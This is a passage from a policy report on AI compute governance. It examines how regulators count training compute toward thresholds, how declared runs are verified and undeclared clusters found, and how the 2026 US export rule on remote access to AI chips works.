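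An inspector can remove much of the uncertainty by writing the permit in quantities that developers count exactly. For a dense model with 70 billion parameters, the simple formula turns a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP into about 2.38 trillion training tokens. The permit could state both numbers, along with the passage length and a separate allowance for generated attempts. The developer's software already counts tokens, so it could stop the run automatically at the limit.

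## Deciding which runs count together

A developer rarely makes a model in a single run. It tests ideas on small models, abandons some attempts, trains on text generated by other models, and keeps changing the model after release. A threshold that applies to each run therefore needs a rule about which of these computations belong to the run. A developer can stay below the threshold by dividing up the work if the rule is too narrow, while a rule that is too broad counts computation that contributed little to the model.

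The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues both cover the main cases. Based on these sources, the table shows which runs count together toward the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Computation | Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed and exploratory runs | Leave out | Leave out |
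| Earlier training of the same model | Count | Count |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Leave out |
| Generating training data with another model | Count, unless the data is public | Count only if the data depends on the model in training |
| Training models that the developer later merges | Count | Count, with any shared base counted once |
| Training existing models that become parts of a larger one | Count | Count only the largest |
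| Changes by another company | The other company becomes responsible above a third of the original compute | No rule proposed |

In most cases, Erben and colleagues count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. The Commission starts with a broader rule, counting everything that contributes to the model's capabilities, and then lists exceptions.

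### Experiments and earlier versions

The Commission does not count computation that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as failed attempts to generate useful data and research projects that lead to more efficient training techniques. Erben and colleagues reason that experiments advance the field in general, much as published papers do, and don't belong to any one model. Counting experiments would also be difficult in practice, because a single experiment may influence five later models and a developer would have no obvious way to divide its operations among them.

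This exception applies only if the developer discards the parameters it trained. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP on a run, dislikes the result and uses another 6 × 10²⁴ on a new run. If the new run starts from scratch, the total is 6 × 10²⁴. If it starts from the abandoned model's parameters, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. The developer therefore needs to record whether each run started from scratch or from existing parameters.

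The Commission treats later versions from the same developer as the same model, so their training compute adds to the total. The total is clear when each version builds on the last, but less clear when versions branch. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then uses another 2 × 10²⁴ each to make a coding version and a medical version from it. Read literally, the guidelines count both versions as one model with a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵. The approach of Erben and colleagues gives 9 × 10²⁴ for each version, which seems better because no single set of parameters received all the training.

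### Teachers, synthetic data and helper models

In distillation, a developer trains a small model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. Erben and colleagues argue that nobody can measure how much of a model's training compute carries over into the data it produces. A developer that uses a rival's model as the teacher may not know how much compute the rival spent. Counting the teacher's training compute would also mean counting it again for every student.

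The choice of rule can make an enormous difference to the student's total. Take a teacher with 250 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. It writes 1 trillion tokens, and the developer uses them to train a student with 8 billion parameters:

- Training the student takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP.
- Adding the computation that generated the text brings the total to about 5.5 × 10²³.
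- Adding the teacher's own training brings it to about 3.1 × 10²⁵.

The Commission uses the middle figure for its 10²⁵ threshold, provided the generated text is private. Its count for the 10²³ threshold is narrower and probably gives the lowest figure. The student would then fall below the usual size for a general-purpose model, although generating its data took ten times as much computation as training the student.

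If synthetic text is public, the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate it, because developers may be unable to tell such text from other public text. The exception doesn't require that someone else published the text, so a developer could reduce its compute total by publishing its own synthetic data, although its competitors could then use the data too.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate most synthetic data, public or private, because a developer can reuse the data for other models and auditors would struggle to trace its origin. They acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count, so the Commission had less freedom here. They would, however, count the compute a teacher model uses to produce probabilities for a student model to match. This distinction is weak, because a developer could store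 and reuse the probabilities for a fixed set of text as easily as the text itself.

Even a rule that counts the compute used to generate training data may miss most of what a student model gains. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude models. If each exchange had 1,000 tokens and came from a model the size of the teacher above, generating them would take about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is less than a thousandth of the EU threshold, and the computation would have run on chips that MiniMax didn't control.

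Erben and colleagues count AlphaGo Zero's search under their second question, but Tülu 405B is a mixed case. Its developers collected answers from several models and had another model grade them. The prompts, answers and grades don't count, because they could help train any model. The forward pass through an earlier copy of Tülu does count, because the probabilities it produces are useless for other models.

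Erben and colleagues make a further exception when two models train each other, and would count the training of both. In a generative adversarial network, one model might generate images while another learns to spot the fakes, and each improves in response to the other. The Commission leaves out the training of auxiliary models and mentions no such exception.

### Merged models

Developers can combine two trained models by averaging their parameters. The Commission counts the computation that trained the parameters being combined, but doesn't say how to count it when both models come from the same base model. Suppose a base model is trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and two copies of it are each trained with another 10²⁴. Counting the base model's training once gives a total of 8 × 10²⁴, and counting it twice gives 1.4 × 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would count it once, which is surely right, since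 those operations happened only once.

They are more lenient when a developer starts a mixture-of-experts model from several existing models. For ten models that took 10²⁵ FLOP each, they would record 10²⁵ for the combination, while the Commission's rule implies 10²⁶. They reason that combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, but had seen no evidence that it would become common.

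The Commission's approach is safer for a rule with serious consequences. Under the alternative, a developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, combine them, and stay below the EU threshold despite using nine times that much compute in total. However, the Commission's total will sometimes overstate what a merged model can do, which may discourage merging, a useful technique. Neither rule affects a developer that keeps its models separate and sends each question to the most suitable one. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the compute of those models, because sending questions to different models doesn't change their parameters.

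### When another company modifies the model

Many companies start with a model that somebody else trained. The European Commission treats a company that modifies such a model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. According to the Commission's FAQ, most fine-tuning will fall below that share.

If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the one-third threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP. To reach it with the 250-billion-parameter teacher above, a modifier would have to train the whole model on about 6.7 trillion more tokens, which would cost roughly $12 million to $56 million. A company that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP would not become a provider, but one that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ would, and its model would be presumed to pose systemic risk because the original was. That company would take on all the systemic-risk duties, but its documentation,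 copyright policy and data summary would only have to cover the modification.

If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant threshold. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the limit in the example. A modifier that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the example model would therefore be a provider if it couldn't estimate the original compute, but not if it could. This gives modifiers a reason to ask the original developer for the figure, and developers can help by publishing it.

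The Commission uses a share instead of a fixed amount because the same new data takes more computation to learn in a larger model. A fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. MIRI's draft treaty sets a fixed limit of 10²³ FLOP for post-training, which the example model would reach after only 67 billion tokens. The Commission also thinks an original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk, so the modifier should assess it.

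The law firm DLA Piper doubts that a third is the right share. It says it has seen institutions fine-tune open models with far less compute and quickly change what the models could do. The Joint Research Centre study has examples that support this. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45 to 68 per cent after further training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. DeepSeek-R1's post-training, which greatly improved its reasoning, took about 20 per cent of the total, or a quarter of the compute spent before it. If a different company had done that work, the company would have stayed below the one-third line.

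The line is only indicative. The underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly, so the Commission could act on a smaller modification. A companion to the Joint Research Centre study proposes identifying new models by changes in their behaviour, which is closer to the real concern but requires testing before and after each modification.

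The one-third rule also leaves a gap. Suppose the original model took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and another company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold, but the modification is less than a third of the original, so the modifier isn't a provider. The original provider's own model is still below the threshold. This can happen whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

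The other gap arises when several companies modify a model in turn. If one company adds 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the 3 × 10²⁵ model and another adds 9 × 10²⁴ to the result, neither crosses the one-third line, although together they have added 60 per cent to the original compute. The Commission compares a single modification with the original and doesn't explain how to treat a series. A drafter could close this gap by counting all changes since the last version that had a responsible provider. Testing the finished model's total against the threshold as well could close the first gap.

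Who made the change also matters. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's online service, the developer may still control the parameters, and the Commission considers that control an important factor. The fine-tuning might then count as part of the original model, and the customer would have no provider duties. DLA Piper warns that modifiers that do become providers must meet those duties immediately. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but a substantially modified version doesn't get the extra time.

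### How OpenAI divided its computing

Rules that leave out experiments ignore most of what a large developer spends on computing. The earlier figures for OpenAI's 2024 spending come from Epoch AI, which based them on press reports about documents OpenAI had shown to investors. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on serving users, and $1 billion on research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies $2 billion of research compute in 2024 and $5 billion for research and training together.

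It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for models released or announced from about the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. For other models, it started from estimates of training compute, such as 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4o and 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP for the video model Sora Turbo. The estimates for the final runs totaled roughly $500 million, about a tenth of the $5 billion.

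The exact share is uncertain, but the final runs are unlikely to make up a majority. Multiplying the high ends of the GPT-4.5 ranges gives $1.2 billion, which would be about a quarter of the total. If OpenAI spread its research costs over three years instead of two, the total would be $6 billion and the share would fall to about 8 per cent. The investor documents date from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter are projections.

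Denain and Wu's newer figures for MiniMax and Z.ai are based on what the two companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Both companies are far smaller than OpenAI. In one year, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development, and Z.ai spent $216 million. MiniMax's share of 22.6 per cent for final runs depends heavily on the estimate for its Hailuo video models. Without those models, the share falls to 12.2 per cent, with a plausible range of 6 to 24 per cent. The 12.2 per cent figure is a low estimate because the total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on experiments for Hailuo.

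OpenAI's spending has also grown. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* cites a projection that the company would spend about $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025.

At the rental rates used earlier, the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent in 2024 on work other than final runs would buy between 8 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The real amount was probably lower because hardware sits idle between experiments, and these figures don't show how large the individual experiments were.

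### A thousand small experiments

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments of 10²² FLOP each in a year. The total is 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and ten times the largest run that MIRI's treaty would allow. Yet each experiment is a tenth of the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models and falls within MIRI's unreported tier. The programme would cost roughly $12 million to $56 million and use about 800 H100s all year at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

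Like the 534 separate runs considered earlier, these experiments give the laboratory knowledge about training rather than one large model. Whether they should count together therefore depends on the threshold's purpose. A rule meant to identify dangerous models can reasonably exclude them, but a rule meant to slow progress towards such models has to include them, because some of that progress comes from these experiments.

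Automated research strengthens the case for paying attention to small runs. If each experiment took a researcher one week to set up and interpret, 1,000 experiments would occupy about 20 people for a year. If AI systems could do this work, the number of experiments would depend less on staff and more on how many chips the laboratory had. A group of three people could then run a programme that once needed a large company.

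Denain and Wu's 2026 figures support part of this argument. They think frontier developers spend so much on experiments because there are many plausible ideas to test. If AI systems made those tests more productive, they would improve the largest part of the research budget. Denain and Wu also point out that a competitor could copy the results for a fraction of the original cost once it knows which ideas work. But their data for MiniMax and Z.ai end in 2025 and don't separate experiments designed by people from those designed by software. The data show how much computing is available for automated research, but they don't measure what automation has already achieved.

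The main counterargument is that small experiments can miss what matters at scale. The largest gain Gundlach and colleagues measured grew with run size. If that pattern holds, automating thousands of small runs would speed up progress less than you would expect from their number, and researchers would still need larger runs to check the results.

Automated research is also difficult to fit into the Commission's guidelines, because the exception for experiments refers to lessons learnt by *humans*. If an AI system runs the experiments, interprets them and chooses the settings for the final run, a literal reader could conclude that the exception no longer applies and every experiment counts. The Commission probably didn't intend this, since a developer's total would then depend on whether a person or a program had read the results. It should clarify the wording before automated research becomes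 routine.

### Counting a developer's annual total

The simplest way to cover the 1,000 experiments is to add up the compute a developer uses for all its training in a year, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with the output of a laboratory. A developer could not then avoid the threshold by splitting its work into smaller runs, and nobody would have to decide which experiment contributed to which model. The drafter would need to count companies under common ownership together and use a rolling twelve-month period so that a developer couldn't avoid the threshold by spreading a programme across New Year. Developers that use the same chips for research and for serving customers would have to account for the two uses separately.

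However, an annual total is a weak indicator of danger, because the same 10²⁵ FLOP could train one model as large as DeepSeek-V4-Pro or 1,000 models that a hobbyist could have trained. The total is therefore a poor basis for a ban, but a reasonable basis for requiring a short report on what the developer is working on.

Universities and shared computing centres have the strongest objection to aggregation. A national centre with 2,000 H100s, running at 40 per cent of peak speed, does about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year. If it serves 500 projects, each uses 5 × 10²² on average, half the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. The researchers may never have met, and the centre's staff don't direct their work, but an annual threshold of 10²⁵ would treat the centre like a company pursuing a single programme. A large university might ration its students' computing as a result, while a small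 company with one ambitious project stayed below the threshold.

A drafter could avoid most of this by counting compute for each group that shares a research programme, rather than for everyone who uses the same building. When several organisations develop a model together, the Commission already has to identify a responsible party, and it usually chooses the coordinator. A similar rule could make the leader of a joint project responsible for its total compute. The computing centre would only have to supply usage records. Companies might present their teams as separate groups, so common ownership is the safer test for them.

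### Regulating the developer or the research

Governments could also regulate large developers as organisations, whatever the size of their individual runs. California's revenue test partly does this, but only for companies that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP on a single model. A test based on annual spending on research and development computing would cover experiments directly. A $100 million threshold would have included OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai in the periods that Epoch AI studied, while a $1 billion threshold would have included only OpenAI. Either threshold would exempt nearly every university.

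The same figures show that the result of a spending test depends heavily on accounting. OpenAI recorded $1 billion for research computing in its 2024 accounts, but Epoch AI estimates that it spent $2 billion that year. Denain and Wu note that Z.ai's disclosed spending covers services it bought from others but not the cost of its own equipment. A developer could therefore move below a threshold by buying chips instead of renting them, unless the rule assigned a rental value to chips the developer owned.

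Even a well-drafted test of size would miss a small group with a very good idea. The remaining option is to restrict particular kinds of research whatever their scale, as MIRI proposes for work that makes general-purpose models more efficient to train. This is the only one of these remedies that would cover a single important experiment of 10²² FLOP. It would also reverse EU policy, since the Commission lists research into more efficient training as an example of computation that developers needn't count.

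A ban on kinds of research would burden universities much more than an annual total would. Researchers can report how much computing they used, but a ban requires an official to judge what an experiment is for and what it might reveal. Much ordinary academic work tries to get better results from less computation, often because the researchers can't afford more. Someone who thinks the next efficiency gain could lead to a catastrophe may accept the harm to universities. For a regulator mainly worried about large developers, a spending test for companies and an annual report from other heavy users would cover most of the computing without requiring anyone to approve research topics.

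## Checking declared runs and finding undeclared ones

A regulator has to check whether the compute reported for a training run is correct, and also look for runs that nobody reported. To check a reported run, it can question the developer and compare records. For an unreported run, it may not know whom to question, so it has to start by finding out who has enough chips for a large run and how they used them.

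### When the duty to notify begins

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act gives a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after its model meets the condition for systemic risk, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. These two dates can be months apart. Suppose a developer reserves 4,000 H100 chips for 100 days and expects to get 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak speed. The run will use about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and pass 10²⁵ after about 73 days. If the two weeks started then, the Commission might first hear of the run on day 87, with 13 days of training left. If the two weeks started when the developer signed the reservation, a month before training, the developer would have to notify the Commission at least two weeks before the run began.

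The Act's wording supports the earlier date, but "known" can be read in more than one way. A research team may hope for a large run long before anyone agrees to pay for it. A lawyer could also argue that nobody knows a run will cross the threshold until it has, since it might fail first. Erben and colleagues propose that developers notify when they commit resources to pre-training. They also want regulators to clarify how certain a developer must be that it will exceed the threshold.

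Committing resources is a good trigger because it usually leaves dated evidence. A company that rents chips signs a contract, and the cloud provider keeps a copy. The trigger works less well for a developer that already owns a large cluster, because it can commit chips by changing an internal schedule. A rule could treat such a developer as committing resources when it allots enough chip time to cross the threshold or when training starts, whichever comes first.

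Some developers will cross the threshold only after pre-training. If a developer commits to a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later decides to add 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, the Commission will have had no warning from the original commitment. The duty to notify should therefore apply again whenever a new commitment would take the total over the threshold. Developers will later cancel some of the runs they give notice of, but they can withdraw a notice with one more letter.

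A rule that requires approval needs an earlier application deadline, before the developer pays for computing time. If a developer can apply after it has paid for 100 days on 4,000 chips, every week of review wastes its money, and officials will be under pressure to approve the run.

### Confirming a declared figure

Erben and colleagues list agreement between the two counting methods as one possible check on a declared figure. The strength of this check depends on who supplies the numbers. If the developer provides the token count and a cloud company provides the chip-hours, the developer can't easily misreport the token count without contradicting the cloud company's figure. If the developer owns the data centre, it supplies both numbers and could misreport them consistently.

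In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter model was trained for 92 days on 2,000 H100s. The cloud company's invoice would show 4.4 million chip-hours. At full 16-bit speed, the chips could have done at most 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. The developer's figure of 6.3 × 10²⁴ implies that they averaged 40 per cent of peak, which is normal. A false figure of 3.2 × 10²⁴ would imply 20 per cent, which is low but still within the usual range. The developer could therefore halve its reported total and remain plausible given the invoice, as long as it also halved the number of training tokens it reported.

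An inspector who suspected this could ask for the checkpoints saved during training. The inspector would need the developer's code and data to repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next on other chips and see whether the results matched. The match would rarely be exact, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. If the checkpoints ran from a random starting model to the released one, and the inspector tested enough of the stretches between them, the developer would have difficulty hiding a long stage of training. Repeating 1 per cent of this run would take about 44,000 chip-hours and cost between $66,000 and $132,000 at the rental rates used earlier.

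Electricity use is a rougher check. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 2,000 chips would use at most about 5.5 million kilowatt-hours in 92 days, before cooling. If the building used three times that much, the developer should be able to say what else was running there. The meter covers the whole site, so the check is most useful when one run takes up nearly all of it. For a developer with its own data centre, the electricity bill may be the only relevant record that another company holds.

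### Working back from runs to chips

These checks all start from a declaration. To establish that nobody carried out an undeclared run above 10²⁶ FLOP, a regulator needs a list of every cluster that could have done one, and an account of how each spent its time. A cluster threshold determines which clusters go on the list. A drafter can derive it from the run threshold:

capacity in FLOP/s = run threshold ÷ (longest plausible run in seconds × utilisation)

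If the longest plausible run lasts a year and chips average 40 per cent of their 16-bit peak, reaching a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP requires a cluster with a peak of 7.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or about 8,000 H100s. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP requires about 800 H100s, and 10²⁴ requires about 80. A single H100 would reach 10²² FLOP in 293 days. The table shows how long clusters of various sizes would need to reach each threshold at the same utilisation.

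| Cluster | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 18 days | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 760 H100s | 9 hours | 38 days | Just over a year | 11 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 H100s | 4 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

President Biden's executive order required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large training runs. The cluster threshold, less well known than the one for runs, covered clusters in a single data centre that could theoretically do 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed. A cluster a tenth that size would not have been reportable, but it could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run within a year. The company would have had to report the run, but if it hadn't, the list of reported clusters would not have helped the government notice.

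Most large clusters do several kinds of work, so a regulator needs more than a list of them. An operator might divide its chips among training, experiments and answering customers' questions, and the regulator would have to check that these uses add up to what the chips could have done. At 40 per cent of peak, 100,000 H100s do about 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. If the operator can't account for 1 per cent of that, the gap is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a run above the EU's threshold. Larger clusters are easier to find, but they need more precise accounts, as larger nuclear reprocessing plants do.

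### The US rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department recently adopted a cluster threshold for a different purpose. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent time on those chips in other countries. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), to stop them from training advanced models this way. BIS calls AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors in the rule.

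Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers such chips abroad now needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million total processing performance (TPP). These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

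TPP, a measure of a chip's capacity, is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length of each operation in bits. An H100 does about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 15,832 TPP. According to the National Law Review (2026), 758 H100s are enough to exceed 12 million TPP, as are 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips or five racks of 72 B200s each. The 758 H100s would need about a megawatt of power. BIS guidance from May 2025 had directed exporters' attention to data centres above 10 megawatts.

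The threshold has no time limit, so the amount of compute it allows depends on how long a customer keeps the chips. At 40 per cent of 16-bit peak, 760 H100s do about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, a little over half the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. In a year they do 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. Training with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation would reach that threshold in a little over six months. So the rule still lets a Chinese company rent enough compute to train a substantial model, but not one near the frontier.

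#### How capacity adds up across sites

The rule adds together capacity at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by putting 400 chips in each of two buildings and running them as one cluster. Developers can spread a single training run over several sites, which a threshold applied to each building separately would miss.

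The definition doesn't obviously cover a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of five unconnected companies. Each data centre would be below the threshold, and the companies might not know about each other's rentals. Training one large model would be harder on chips that aren't linked, but the customer could use them for separate experiments. A regulator that wanted to count the chips together would need to collect records by customer instead of by site.

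The rule also applies to indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a licence may be necessary when the data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but is training models for a Chinese company. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their owner starts using them for restricted customers.

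#### Who has to know what

BIS enforces most of this through the companies that sell chips. To show that it didn't know about a restricted use, a seller has to find out how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre refuses or can't answer, BIS presumes that the seller knew, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead with the sale. A data centre in Norway with no Chinese customers may therefore have to explain its customer checks to get its next delivery.

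These checks identify customers but not what they train. The main exception concerns systems that recommend products or content, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Chips used only for this work don't need a licence if the exporter files information with BIS. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exception excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software.

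Exemptions based on purpose are again hard to verify. The newsletter ChinaTalk reports that DayOne, which runs the two largest data centres in the Malaysian state of Johor, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company with a leading short-video platform, probably ByteDance. ByteDance needs a lot of computing power to recommend videos, and it also trains language models. The same chips can do either job, so BIS couldn't tell from a list of customers whether the exception applies. It would need records of what the chips ran, or would have to trust the filing.

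#### Legal status and limits

The rule took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, so it is in force while BIS takes comments and may still revise it. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027. Data centres that already provide a "significant" amount of computing to restricted companies must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February, or face future export restrictions. A&O Shearman notes that the rule doesn't define a "significant volume" for this purpose, though 12 million TPP is the natural reading.

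BIS's authority over rented computing is open to dispute. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had supported a bill to extend its powers to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. BIS routinely controls where chips go, so the limits on new shipments are probably easier to defend legally than a requirement that foreign data centres seek permission to provide a service.

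BIS also now says that a control it adopted in 2023 has always covered chips exported for a data centre where a restricted company uses more than half of the computing. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. Because the test depends on the company's share of the computing, it could apply to a data centre far smaller than 12 million TPP, so an operator can't treat the new threshold as a safe harbour.

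For someone drafting a safety rule, the larger limitation is that this export rule, which is meant to protect US national security, does not impose duties on American, French or Japanese developers based on the size of their training runs. It also does not currently cover chips inside the United States. ChinaTalk notes that a Chinese company could rent chips in Virginia, but expects the government to close this gap.

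ChinaTalk also doubts how well the rule will work. It estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the computing that Chinese developers can use to train their most advanced models, equal to roughly 1.2 million H100s. In its model, each additional 10 percentage points of rented computing that the rule blocks would delay China's growth in frontier computing by a little over a month by the end of 2028. But restricted companies have often obtained chips or computing through intermediaries that look harmless. US authorities have confirmed a criminal investigation of one company, Megaspeed, which reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Customer checks did not prevent purchases on that scale, so a safety regulator shouldn't assume that they would reveal a developer determined to hide.

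### Records, inspections and insiders

Cloud providers keep billing records of how many chips each customer rented and for how long. A regulator can use these records to calculate the most computation a customer could have done, and to see whether thousands of chips worked together for months, as they do in a large training run. The records can't show which model the customer trained. They also miss customers that split their work among several providers, unless the providers all report to the same place, and they don't cover developers that own their chips.

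Sales records can partly fill that last gap. The November rule also requires licences to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there are more likely to pass them on. Recipients with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports listing the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the type and number of chips, their TPP and the date. Similar reports from every country would give a regulator a good first list of who could carry out a large run, though it would become less accurate as owners resold or moved chips.

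Outsiders can find very large sites without anybody's records because new data centres are hard to hide, but the companies using them can fairly easily keep their names private. Using data from Epoch AI, ChinaTalk counted about 700,000 H100-equivalents of capacity added between January and October 2026 at sites in Johor and on the Indonesian island of Batam, but could say only that the tenants were likely Chinese.

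An inspector inside the building can count the chips, see how the operator has connected them and read the logs of what they have run. Inspection is the best way to settle a specific doubt, such as why a site used more electricity than its declared work would need. But the operator can delete or move the logs and model files from a finished run, so an inspector who arrives a month later may find only what the operator chose to keep. Inspections work better if operators must keep their logs for several years and if a missing log is itself an offence.

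Erben and colleagues also recommend protecting whistleblowers. An employee may know things that no meter records, such as that a declared experiment was really the first half of a forbidden run. California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered employees for reporting catastrophic dangers or violations of the law, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report inside the company. It covers only employees who assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer who notices an undeclared run may not be protected. A rule that depended on such reports would need to cover these engineers, contractors and data-centre staff.

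A report from an insider can tell inspectors where to look, but the absence of reports is weak evidence that no undeclared run took place. South Korea's laser enrichment went unreported for four years, although about 14 scientists took part. A frontier training run involves many more people, which makes a leak more likely, but a run on 16 chips may involve only one person.

### Why small clusters are the hardest to check

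Under MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring starts at clusters of 16 H100s. At 40 per cent of 16-bit peak, such a cluster reaches 10²² FLOP in about 18 days and 10²⁴ in five years. MIRI calculates 730 days for 10²⁴ by assuming the full 16-bit speed. A developer could match that speed by training with 8-bit numbers at 50 per cent of the 8-bit peak, so the assumption is reasonable for someone trying to get the most out of a small cluster.

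Few people would wait five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so MIRI's ban on runs above that size is fairly well protected. Its lower thresholds are less protected. In one year, 16 H100s at the slower speed could do 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is twenty times the size at which a run needs approval and twice the treaty's limit for post-training. The run would be illegal without permission, but the cluster would be too small to require registration. Even a limit of one chip would not fully solve this, as the calculation for 10²² FLOP showed.

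MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't monitor 16-chip clusters reliably. Sixteen H100s fit in two servers and draw about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as two or three home chargers for electric cars, so nobody could recognise them from a satellite image or an electricity bill. The number of possible sites would also overwhelm inspectors. If owners divided 1.2 million H100s into groups of 16, inspectors would have 75,000 clusters to check, compared with about 1,600 for groups of 760.

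A regulator could more easily track chips that have not yet been sold. If every new chip had a registered owner who had to report any sale, an unexplained gap in the register would at least show that some chips were missing. This would not locate the many chips already in use. A government would have to ask their owners to come forward, and those who planned to break the rule would have the most reason not to.

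This affects which duties make sense in the lower tiers. A duty to notify can still be useful when some developers ignore it, because most universities and companies will comply and the regulator will learn what typical runs look like. A ban or an approval requirement for runs of the same size is less satisfactory, because it restricts the developers who obey while giving little assurance about those who don't. Developers also have more reason to break it as better methods make small runs more productive.

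### What the checks cost

Some of the burden is ordinary paperwork. ChinaTalk reports that BIS expects about a hundred more licence applications a year under the November rule, and that its processing times have risen sharply. If a safety rule applied the same threshold to developers everywhere, the number would be much higher, because the rule would also cover domestic companies and many university computing centres.

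At 16 chips, the checks would apply to people who have never dealt with a regulator. A student can rent two eight-chip servers for $24 to $48 an hour at the rates used earlier. A provider that had to verify the student's identity and ask about the purpose of the work might spend more on the check than it earned from an afternoon's rental. Some providers would probably stop accepting small customers. A rule could reduce this burden by exempting rentals below, say, 1,000 chip-hours, but it would then need to count repeated rentals by the same person together.

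A more serious objection from large developers is that these checks could expose trade secrets. A record of chips and dates alone can reveal when a competitor started its next model and roughly how large it is. Code and data reveal much more, including the methods that made the model better than its rivals'. Under MIRI's treaty, American and Chinese inspectors would both see the code and data, and each government would have to accept that the other might learn something useful. Data centre operators have a similar worry about the November rule, because a chip seller that reviews their customer checks may learn who their customers are.

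Customers also put private information on these machines. A hospital that trains a model on patient records can tell a regulator how many chips it used without revealing anything about its patients, but it can't share the training data as freely. Inspectors could repeat part of the run on the hospital's own computers and take away only the result. This protects patients' privacy, but the inspectors then have to be sure the computers are doing what they appear to do.

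Regulators can limit the intrusion by routinely collecting only the owner's name, the number of chips and the hours of use, and requesting logs, code or a visit only when those figures are inconsistent. A register of every large cluster and its users would still need good protection, because it would be valuable to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Keeping each site's records separate and deleting old ones on schedule would limit the damage from a single breach, but would also make it harder to notice a customer that had spread its work across many providers.
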